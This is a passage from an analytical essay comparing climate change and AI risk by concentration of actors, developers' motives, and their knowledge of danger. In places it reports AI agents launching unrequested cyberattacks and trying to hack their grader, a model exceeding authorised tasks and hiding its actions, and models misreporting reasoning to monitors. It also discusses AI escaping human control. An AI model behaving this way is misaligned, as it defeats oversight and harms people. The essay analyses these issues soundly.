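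Countries lie between the companies and the individuals. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database, attributes 33.1 per cent of fossil CO2 emissions in 2024 to China, 11.7 per cent to the United States, 8.0 per cent to India and 5.1 per cent to Russia. The newest estimates, in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), are similar, with China at 32 per cent, the United States at 13, India at 8 and the European Union at 6. Some of this concentration only reflects the countries' large populations. According to EDGAR, the six largest emitters of greenhouse gases, counting the European Union as one, produce 61.8 per cent of the total and have 51.4 per cent of the world's people.

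The number of actors also depends on whether the count includes past emissions. Britain produced more than 60 per cent of fossil CO2 in 1850, but a Center for Global Development working paper (2026) attributes only about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since that year to developed countries as a group. Their share since 1990 is much lower, and adding the emissions of former colonies or of imported goods makes relatively little difference. The fossil economy was created mainly by Britain and the other early industrial countries, but the actors who maintain it now include Coal India and the Chinese coal company CHN Energy, the second and third largest producers in the world.

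### The concentration index

Counts like "32 producers make up half" are hard to compare because they depend on the threshold chosen, in this case half. Economists who study competition use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which includes every actor. It is the sum of the squares of each actor's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same score. Squaring gives large actors extra weight, so a firm with a 30 per cent share adds nine times as much as a firm with 10 per cent. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

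InfluenceMap does not publish an index, but its table of 166 producers is enough to calculate one. Squaring each producer's share of the world total and adding the results gives about 125, the equivalent of 80 equal producers. That is more than the 32 companies that account for half of the world's emissions because the index also covers the other half, which comes from many smaller companies. The same calculation for EDGAR's countries gives about 1,360, the equivalent of a little over seven equal countries, with China alone contributing four fifths of the score.

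Fossil fuel production is not concentrated by the standards of competition policy. The largest producer, Saudi Aramco, has a 4.28 per cent share, which is too small to concern competition regulators.

### Chips

The AI supply chain contains several monopolies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the chain. The finest circuits on a chip must be printed with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that do this, which gives the maximum score of 10,000. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, for a score of 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 firms of equal size. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-speed memory, for a score of 4,174, or 2.4 equal firms. Factories in Taiwan produce 92 per cent of the most advanced processors. China produces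 about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts.

The market share of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is less clear. Akimitsu gives one firm about 86 per cent of the market for AI processors. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of just over 13 million of its H100 chips by the end of 2025. The research group put total sales by all companies at about 20 million, which would make Nvidia's share roughly two thirds. Google and Amazon now design their own chips, which weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but not TSMC's.

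Akimitsu also asks whether geology explains any of this. For every mineral with known reserves, the index is lowest for ore in the ground and highest at the refinery. Copper scores 1,206 for mining and 2,584 for refining. Gallium has no deposits of its own and is extracted from aluminium ore, which is common. China dominates the gallium supply because it built the capacity to extract it. Similarly, Gordon found that the English textile districts had plenty of unused water power. Natural resources did not determine people's investment decisions in either case.

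These bottlenecks are the most concentrated part of the chain, but they are poor evidence about who causes the danger from AI. ASML could stop the production of advanced chips by refusing to sell its machines, but it cannot decide what anyone trains on those chips, how carefully they do it, or whether they release the result. Akimitsu points out that the supplier of a cheap but essential input has little influence until it stops supplying altogether, because if the input accounts for 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 1 per cent. Like fire in Malm's argument, a lithography machine is necessary without being the cause. Suppliers who can withhold something matter much more for designing a treaty than for assigning blame.

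### Owning compute and using it

AI compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is closer to the decisions that matter. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The other 29 per cent includes everything Chinese companies own, apart from smuggled chips. Google has about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. Even if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had equal shares of the rest of the 71 per cent, the index would be about 1,150, equivalent to fewer than nine equal owners, and a less even split would raise it.

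However, chip owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A supplier like Oracle has little say over what OpenAI trains.

Use is therefore the better measure of who causes the danger, but it is harder to estimate. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of calculations per second. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming a typical mix of Nvidia chips. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic, 1.19 million, relies on a memo to investors in which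 OpenAI, a rival, described Anthropic's size. The figures for Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Meta's AI laboratory (1 million) depend on guesses about how much of each parent company's computing goes to frontier AI and how much to choosing advertisements. The range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.55 million, so it could easily have had more compute than OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Together the five labs had a little over 6 million. Between 12 and 16 million were in operation worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, image generators, open-weight models and smaller developers' projects, among other things.

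If everyone outside the five counts as tiny, those figures give an index between 330 and 580 for the use of AI compute, equivalent to about 17 to 30 equal users. This is a lower limit on the concentration. Counting only the five would give a much higher index, about 2,200, but any five actors score at least 2,000 when counted alone, and the five biggest fossil fuel producers would score about the same.

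AI compute is probably becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute and both kept growing at OpenAI's 2025 rate, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that anyone could finance such growth for long without an economic transformation. Companies can also gain compute quickly by renting it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic.

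### Twenty developers or five

The companies that train the models have most of the causal agency in the ordinary sense, because they choose the training methods, decide how much testing is enough and decide when to release. Using data from Epoch AI, Akimitsu reports a concentration index of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 firms of equal size. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated layer of the industry.

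Akimitsu is right about competition, but the index understates how few developers are at the top, because it counts every release equally. If twenty organisations each publish five models in a year, the index is 500, even if three of them are far ahead and the rest are adapting older methods. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, so it cannot be limited to systems at or near the highest capability. A firm that publishes a flagship model in six sizes also counts for more in the index than a firm that publishes only one model, even if that one model is the best in the world.

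Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Revenue doesn't measure capability, especially for firms that give their models away, but compute and revenue both suggest a leading group much smaller than twenty. It would include the five large American users of compute and a few Chinese developers. Its exact size is unknown because Epoch AI (2026) has not yet estimated the Chinese firms' compute.

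Concentration is clearer by country. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, which is equivalent to 1.8 countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July, so the figure for 2025, the last full year, is safer to use. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that year and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,000, or 2.5 countries with equal shares.

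The table compares the two dangers. The index for owners and users of compute is a minimum, so the number of equal-sized actors beside it is a maximum.

| Danger | Actors | Index | Equal-sized actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Producers of fossil fuel and cement, 2024 | about 125 | 80 |
| Climate change | Countries, by fossil CO2, 2024 | about 1,360 | 7 |
| AI | Makers of extreme ultraviolet machines | 10,000 | 1 |
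| AI | Firms doing advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI | Makers of high-speed memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI | Owners of AI compute, end of 2025 | 1,150 or more | 9 or fewer |
| AI | Users of AI compute, end of 2025 | 330 to 580 or more | 17 to 30 or fewer |
| AI | Developers, by models released, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| AI | Countries, by models released, 2025 | about 4,000 | 2.5 |
| AI | Countries, by models released, January to July 2026 | 5,539 (provisional) | 1.8 |

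The most natural comparison is between the companies that develop AI models and the companies that produce fossil fuel. By this measure, AI is about four times as concentrated, and by country it is about three times as concentrated. These ratios are rough because a model release and a tonne of CO2 are very different units, but AI is more concentrated in both comparisons, and counting releases probably understates its concentration. The leading AI companies are also nearly all private, while states own most of the largest fossil fuel producers. On numbers alone, the claim that a small part of humanity is responsible is stronger for AI than for climate change today, and roughly as strong as the same claim about Britain and climate change in 1850.

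### What spreads AI more widely

Four things complicate this conclusion. The most important is that some developers give their models away. They publish the trained parameters of these open-weight models, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many different models, and American developers for 33 per cent. OpenRouter attracts people looking for cheap models, and Akimitsu warns that it is not a census. The revenue figures suggest that it is rather unrepresentative.

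Other developers trail the frontier by some months, so frontier developers will normally be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability. For a short time, only a few organisations can misuse it or lose control of it. After that, a large and unknown number of people can run something similar, and nobody can recall the copies. Causal agency over any particular level of capability therefore starts out concentrated and becomes diffuse. It stays partly concentrated because every copy of a model inherits the goals that one developer's training gave it. If those goals are bad, ten thousand people running the model are not ten thousand independent causes. However, some people will retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and each of them adds a separate cause.

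Better algorithms also reduce the advantage of size, because they let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. Even a very large training run can use only a small share of the world's compute. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips to train its biggest Llama 3 model in 2024, which Epoch AI describes as one of the largest known training runs at the time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to roughly a hundred times as much compute, and the world had enough for 750 to 1,000 clusters of the size Meta used.

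One reason there are not hundreds of frontier developers is that the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, so a cluster that was large enough in 2024 is soon too small. Another reason is that the final training run is only part of the cost, because a developer first has to run many experiments to find out what to train and how. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. Once a method becomes known, others can use it for much less than the big developers paid to discover it. The present concentration will not last if discoveries leak quickly, but it may increase if the leaders keep them secret and use AI to find the next ones.

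AI also has more than a billion users, but they contribute to its danger less directly than people who burn fuel contribute to climate change. A driver produces CO2 by driving, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe produces a little revenue, and the danger comes from what the company does with it. Users do help to cause the growth of AI. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI expects this kind of growth to let Anthropic and OpenAI obtain a larger share of the world's compute. Sharp's point about the consumers and workers who sustained capitalism applies to these users with little change.

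The public also wrote most of the text the models learned from. This gives writers a reasonable claim to a share of the profits, but it does very little to make them a cause of the danger. Many did not know their writing was being used this way, and removing any one person's writing would have made no noticeable difference to any model. If contributing unknowingly were enough, the English sheep farmers who supplied wool to steam-powered mills would share the blame for global warming.

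### Additive and single-source harm

A share of carbon and a share of AI do not mean the same thing, because actions cause harm in different ways in the two cases. The comparison so far does not account for this difference.

Climate change is an additive harm, meaning that it grows with the sum of many contributions, none of which would be enough alone. CSIRO reports that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 degrees. The limit for 2 degrees is 1,035 billion tonnes from now, so the extra half a degree takes about 885 billion tonnes. The fuel that Saudi Aramco sold in 2024 produced 1.65 billion tonnes, which on these figures adds just under a thousandth of a degree. If Saudi Aramco closed and nobody replaced its oil, world emissions would fall by about 4 per cent, less than the 5.7 per cent fall in the first year of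 the Covid pandemic.

A single producer can, however, be enough to bring about a particular disaster. InfluenceMap cites a 2025 study by Quilcaille and colleagues, which found that the emissions of any one of the 14 largest producers were enough to make possible more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. The finding concerns certain extreme events and everything a company has sold over its history. It does not mean that any producer could have caused global warming by itself.

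One actor's failure could be enough to cause harm from misaligned AI. If one developer trained a system capable of escaping human control and killing people on a vast scale, it might not help that every other developer had been cautious. With climate change, by contrast, a country with clean energy lowers the world's average emissions.

Suppose there are five AI developers, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real risk. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. Removing one developer lowers it to about 7.8 per cent.

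Removing one of five equal developers cuts the risk by nearly a fifth, much as removing one of five equal polluters cuts pollution by a fifth. The two cases differ when the number of actors grows. Breaking up Saudi Aramco into ten companies would not affect the climate if together they sold the same amount of oil, because only total emissions matter. In the AI model, going from five developers to twenty, each with the same 2 per cent chance, raises the yearly risk from 9.6 to 33 per cent, because each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. A world with fewer developers would have more obvious culprits and, other things being equal, less danger. This creates a conflict for people who want to avoid both concentrated power and extinction, and it is the main reason open-weight models divide people who otherwise agree about AI.

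Developers use similar methods and might all fail for the same reason. If they would all fail together or not at all, five developers would be no more dangerous than one, and removing one would not reduce the danger. Competition has the opposite effect, because developers racing one another may each take more risks than a single developer would. Assuming that developers fail independently simplifies the calculation, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

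Some dangers from AI are additive, including job losses, growing electricity use and the slow corrosion of democracy that Butterick worries about. Many companies and customers each contribute a little to these harms. An index of market shares is a fair guide to responsibility for them, much as it is for carbon.

A developer's size could be a badly misleading guide to how much it adds to the risk from misaligned AI. Suppose four of five developers are careful and each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while the fifth is careless and has an 8 per cent chance. The total risk is 9.8 per cent. Removing a careful developer lowers it only to 9.4 per cent, but removing the careless one lowers it to 2 per cent. The careless developer might well be the smallest of the five, with a tenth of their compute and a twentieth of their customers. A coal company that small could cause only a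 small part of the damage from climate change.

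## What drives the builders and what they know

A small group can cause a danger out of motives everyone shares, such as curiosity, so the fossil-capital objection needs its second premise, that the few people responsible were motivated by their economic position rather than by human nature. Malm had to infer the mill owners' motives largely from what steam and water cost them, whereas the builders of AI publish long essays about their motives and about how their work might end in disaster.

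### Nuclear war, climate change and AI

Near the end of his 2009 essay, Chakrabarty compares anxiety about global warming to the old fear of nuclear war. In the Eurozine text, he says that a nuclear war would have been "a conscious decision" by the powerful, whereas climate change is an unintended consequence of human actions. This difference affects the second premise, because historians can ask why a leader made a decision, but millions of people with unrelated motives can together produce an unintended consequence.

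Several AI companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. The work is deliberate, but hardly anyone doing it wants a catastrophe. The closest parallel is probably the building of nuclear arsenals. The American and Soviet governments made thousands of warheads on purpose, hoped never to use them, and knew roughly what would happen if they did. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, also compares AI to the nuclear arms race in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He wants the United States and China to agree on limits for AI, as the superpowers eventually did for nuclear weapons.

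The parallel with nuclear weapons fails in one respect. Barring an accident, someone has to order a nuclear attack, but a misaligned AI could do damage without an order, so a leader might have no later chance to refuse. The decisions to train and deploy a model could be the last that any human makes about the outcome, so they matter more than the decision to build one more warhead did.

A few people in the industry may not regard the outcome as a catastrophe. David Krueger, an AI researcher since before OpenAI existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some of them want AI to replace humanity, as "the natural next step in evolution" (openparliament.ca). Larry Page's remarks fit that description, but most of the companies' leaders say they want humanity to survive.

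Chakrabarty's description of climate change fits some periods better than others. The Robinson brothers could not have known in 1786 that their steam engine would help to warm the planet, since histories of the science usually begin with the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius in the 1890s. An oil executive in 1985 could not claim that the warming effect of fossil fuels was unknown.

### What the oil companies knew

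In 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Other documents then showed that much of the industry had known too. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes) traces this knowledge back to at least the 1950s for the largest American oil and gas trade association, the 1960s for the coal industry, and the 1970s for electric utilities, the oil company Total, General Motors and Ford.

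Earlier studies had mostly examined the wording of Exxon's documents. Supran and his colleagues compared the warming that the company's scientists had projected with the warming that followed. In a conference abstract with the same title, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) report that most of the projections were accurate and at least as skilful as those of academic and government models. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age, correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable, and made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon the world could emit while keeping warming below two degrees.

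ExxonMobil's public statements were very different. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating the uncertainties, promoting a myth of global cooling and "feigning ignorance" about when warming would be measurable.

The comparison with academic models slightly helps Exxon's defense, because it suggests that the company had no great secret. Government scientists could make similar forecasts, and James Hansen of NASA warned a Senate committee about global warming in 1988. From then on, American politicians also knew what they were permitting, so they share the blame for the emissions that followed, though not for what Exxon told the public.

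### What AI developers say and do

AI companies have stated their fears publicly. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for slowing AI down, and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his alarm at an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm with better skills and equally bad aims could take over the entire internet. He adds that similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

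The companies have also taken some action. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but did not reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done.

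Anthropic has adopted a modest limit on how fast it develops AI. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Some employees think this falls well short of what the danger requires. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or misreport it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop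 training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage.

AI developers have been much more open than the oil companies were. But outsiders can't examine the most powerful models, and they know about the disagreements over those models largely because employees talked to a reporter. The developers' knowledge is also less exact. Exxon's scientists projected a rise in temperature that anyone could later check against measured temperatures. Amodei can describe incidents and say what he fears, but he has no comparable way to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

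### Foresight and blame

Chakrabarty distinguishes people who are "retrospectively guilty" of climate change, because of what they have already emitted, from those who are "prospectively guilty" because of what they will emit. He borrowed the terms from a discussion led by the philosopher Peter Singer. Much of the blame for climate change is retrospective, and it falls partly on people who died before anyone understood the harm. Blame for an AI catastrophe is all prospective. Those who would deserve it are alive, know about the danger and can still change what they do.

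Many American states grade guilt by state of mind. A person acts with purpose if he wants the harm, with knowledge if he is practically certain of it, recklessly if he consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he should have noticed the risk but didn't. By these definitions, the early mill owners were not even negligent about the climate. Oil executives in the 1980s knew that burning their industry's products would cause warming, although each company supplied only a small part of the fuel. AI developers do not know that a catastrophe will happen. The charge against them would be recklessness, and Amodei himself uses the word "reckless" for building AI too fast.

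A developer that states the danger openly can no longer answer this charge by saying it did not know. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, argues that AI has no fixed level of danger, and that decisions by developers and governments can make it much safer or much less safe. Ten months earlier, Amodei had traced AI back to the transistor and the control of fire. The two statements are compatible, because AI could be inevitable while its dangers are not, but the later one makes it much harder for him to use a second defence, which is to blame those dangers on humanity as a whole.

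A company that trains powerful systems has a duty to find out whether they are dangerous. If it stayed silent, it would be guilty either of failing to look or of hiding what it found. Counting a public warning toward its guilt may still seem to punish honesty, since its lawyers will then tell it to keep quiet. An airline that tells passengers about a cracked wing has treated them better than one that conceals it, but if it takes off anyway, it can't claim that the crash was unforeseeable.

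Some critics believe the warnings are only publicity, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Krueger calls this "demonstrably false", because researchers worried about extinction decades before these companies had anything to sell. He grants that executives may sometimes exaggerate. If a company did invent the danger, it would not be reckless, but it would have deceived the public by overstating a risk, whereas Exxon understated one.

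Whether the risk is justifiable depends partly on why the developers are taking it and whether anything would change if they stopped.

### Four explanations of the race

The simplest explanation is profit. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks the development of any new technology "bends toward money". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that his commercial ambitions come first. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

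The sale of shares is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because a company with no interest in money for its own sake would still need a great deal of it to stay at the frontier, and selling shares is a normal way to raise it. But that need makes profit matter whatever the founders believe. Ferguson mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years, and investors will not supply sums like that without expecting a return. A founder who neglects profit will fall behind one who pursues it. Competition can therefore select for companies that act as if profit were their main goal, even if many of their founders had other goals.

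Rivalry between states could also drive the race. Ferguson describes two races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China, and argues that the American government consciously decided not to regulate. The government's legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a national strategy for "global AI dominance". In May President Trump postponed an order on voluntary review of new models, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. In June he signed a weaker version, asking some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. Ferguson thinks that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the pressure on American companies to behave badly.

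This rivalry with China is hard to separate from profit, because companies use it to argue against regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that rules on AI would help China gain superiority. That may be right, but people with money in AI would have reason to say so even if it were wrong.

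Amodei says that belief in a mission drives him. He began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says he founded Anthropic to show that a careful company could succeed, which would push its rivals to be careful too. When new employees join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A mill owner had no such reason to buy a steam engine. Other people in AI may have a very different mission, such as the wish Krueger described to be succeeded by machines.

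The remaining explanation, a general human drive to invent, is the only one that would make the second premise clearly false. But people do not build everything they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human being. Curiosity may explain why researchers worked on AI for decades with little money, but not why investors now pay for data centres that use as much electricity as a city, or why they fund AI rather than something else.

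Several of these explanations are probably true at once, which is one reason no single fact will settle which is right. But they lead to different predictions about what would slow the race.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Developers slow down when lawsuits or expensive capital make speed unprofitable | Developers repeatedly accept large losses in order to be careful |
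| State rivalry | American developers slow down after China agrees to verifiable limits, or governments pay for AI when investors stop | The race continues unchanged after such an agreement |
| Belief in a mission | A leading developer stops when it no longer thinks it can build AI safely | Developers lower their standards whenever these become expensive |
| Human drive to invent | People in many societies keep advancing the frontier without money, rivalry or a cause | Work at the frontier stops wherever funding and official support stop |

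The actions of 2026 are only weak tests of the companies' motives. OpenAI lost some sales by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits a concern for safety. But customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company interested only in profit might have done the same. Delaying the training of a new model is a better test, because the developer gives up some of its lead. According to Parekh, however, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its plans, so the company has not yet shown what it would do if restraint lost shareholders money.

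Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next, but Anthropic has so far imposed only a 14-day wait on itself. The company describes its measures as first steps and may extend them. Still, the gap of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much more caution it thinks everyone should exercise but will not yet exercise alone. This suggests that competition limits what the company does, whatever its founders intended. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the promise includes no threshold, which makes it harder to test.

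The second premise therefore fits AI less well than steam. Some of the founders acted from hopes and fears that had little to do with their economic position, although investors and competition explain much of the scale and speed of what followed. National rivalry is not an economic motive either, but it drives governments rather than human beings in general. The premise's rejection of human nature as the explanation is much better supported than its claim that economic position explains the builders' behavior.

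### "If we don't, someone else will"

Krueger told the Canadian committee that the leaders of AI companies are a few years away from "building something they are scared of". He believes they would like something to stop the race but don't think anything can. He says their motives include the desire to make money and the thought that "if we don't do it, somebody else will." This thought is better understood as a defence than as a motive, since it explains why people continue with something they already had another reason to do.

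1. If our company stops, another will build equally powerful AI at about the same time.
2. The other company's AI will be at least as dangerous as ours.
3. Our stopping would therefore not make the world any safer.
4. Nobody deserves blame for an act that makes no difference to the outcome.
5. We therefore do nothing wrong by building AI.

Let *p* be the yearly risk of catastrophe from the company's own work. If the company stops, a replacement appears with probability *r* and brings a yearly risk of *q*. The company's presence may also make its rivals hurry, which adds a yearly risk of *a*. If we ignore the small chance of two catastrophes at once, the company adds *p* + *a* − *rq* to the yearly risk, so stopping would make the world safer if this number is positive.

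Suppose that the company's risk, *p*, and its replacement's, *q*, are both 2 per cent, that a replacement is certain, and that the company does not make anyone hurry. The company then adds no risk, and the claim that stopping would make no difference is correct. If a replacement has only an even chance of appearing, the company adds one percentage point of risk. If a replacement is certain but more careless, with a risk of 3 per cent, the company's departure would raise the total risk by one point. But if its presence also adds 1.5 points by making rivals hurry, its departure would lower the total by half a point, even though it is more careful than its replacement. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

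Amodei makes a stronger claim than the five steps require. He says Anthropic can reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it, which means *q* is high enough to outweigh everything else. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", so he accepts that *a* is more than zero. His case depends on which effect is larger, and a company is poorly placed to judge this about itself.

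If the leading AI company stopped, a rival that needed six months to catch up would not fully replace it during that time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time well. If so, even a few months could help, and the leader might provide them by stopping. The delay would help less if the next company wasted it or was much more reckless.

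An oil company can also argue that if it stopped pumping, a competitor would supply the same oil. The competitor's oil would do about as much damage per barrel, so this argument hardly ever gives an oil company a positive reason to continue. It can give a careful AI developer one, because a replacement developer could be far more or far less dangerous.

A company may deserve blame even if the outcome would have been the same without it. A thief who takes a laptop from an unlocked car is guilty even if another thief would have taken it ten minutes later. We blame people for what they do, given what they know, and not only for the difference their actions make. If only that difference counted, two thieves who were each ready to replace the other would both be innocent.

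Replaceability can still affect what someone ought to do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A person who cares only about outcomes should tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the fact that the work would be George's own and would go against his deepest commitments. But even someone who thinks George should take the job has to show that he would slow the research down. Amodei's argument has the same form, so it needs evidence that Anthropic makes AI safer on balance, beyond the claim that someone else would do the work anyway.

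The defence also becomes self-fulfilling when every company uses it. Suppose five developers would each stop if they expected the other four to stop. Each expects the others to continue, so all five continue and every prediction comes true. Stopping together could have prevented this outcome, at least until somebody else caught up, but one developer stopping alone could not have changed it. With climate change, by contrast, each producer that stops lowers emissions a little, unless others replace all its output.

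A company in this position should at least try to change what the others expect. Amodei has done some of this with his September proposal. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to it, which makes it harder for any of the three to say that the others would never slow down. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. Karpf distrusts the whole plan because he thinks every part of it benefits Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise any part that gets in its way.

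Even if the American companies agreed to slow down, they could still say that China would continue. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he rejects a complete stop partly for this reason. But this is an argument for staying ahead, which a country can do without going as fast as possible. Amodei himself thinks developers could slow down together without giving up the American lead.

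Krueger thinks the leaders' basic mistake is to believe that nobody can stop the race. He argues that it could not continue at anything like its present pace if no company anywhere could get enormous numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to make such a limit physically plausible. It is much less clear that governments would agree to impose one, and President Trump's remarks in May were not encouraging. An executive could therefore be wrong that the race is unstoppable but right that it is unlikely to stop soon.

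### Socialist states

Private profit does not seem necessary for people to do dangerous things, since countries that abolished it did them too. Chakrabarty says that there was never "any principled difference" between capitalist and socialist societies in their use of fossil fuels, and the Soviet Union is the largest entry in InfluenceMap's historical table of producers. The Soviet Union also built nuclear and biological weapons, and was not noticeably more careful than capitalist countries. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. A socialist superpower would presumably want advanced AI for the same military reasons as any other, and the Chinese state already directs and pays for part of China's AI industry.

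This is a good objection to the claim that capitalism alone explains either danger. Malm and Hornborg would have to accept that a country could abolish private ownership and keep both its coal mines and its data centres. But the objection does not show that the species is to blame, because the Soviet leadership was a tiny part of humanity, and Soviet citizens had even less influence over the country's coal output than American shareholders had over Exxon's. It shifts some blame from companies to governments, but very little to farmers in Kazakhstan or anyone else who had no say.

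The economic system could still affect the speed of the race. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps much of the gain, while other people bear most of the risk. A government has to consider unemployment, unrest and its own survival as well as growth and military power, so it may have more reasons to hesitate. The leading developers are nearly all private companies, as this argument would predict. But no socialist superpower has an equally advanced computer industry, so we can't compare the two systems. A government that feared losing a war also might not hesitate.

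Capitalists and communists both raced for dangerous technology, and a defender of species framing could attribute this to something they had in common, such as a human tendency to compete. But the superpowers also agreed to limit their arsenals and ban some nuclear tests, without any change in human nature. On Ferguson's account, their policies changed after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to a war that neither wanted.

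## Whether a non-human agent takes the blame from its makers

People who think the fossil-capital objection is weaker for AI often argue that a misaligned AI would have its own goals, not those of any company, class or country. If it killed people in pursuit of those goals, the AI might seem to be to blame, and it might matter much less that only a few firms had built it. The same argument can't be made about coal, because the carbon dioxide it emits has no goals.

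### What goals add to the causal chain

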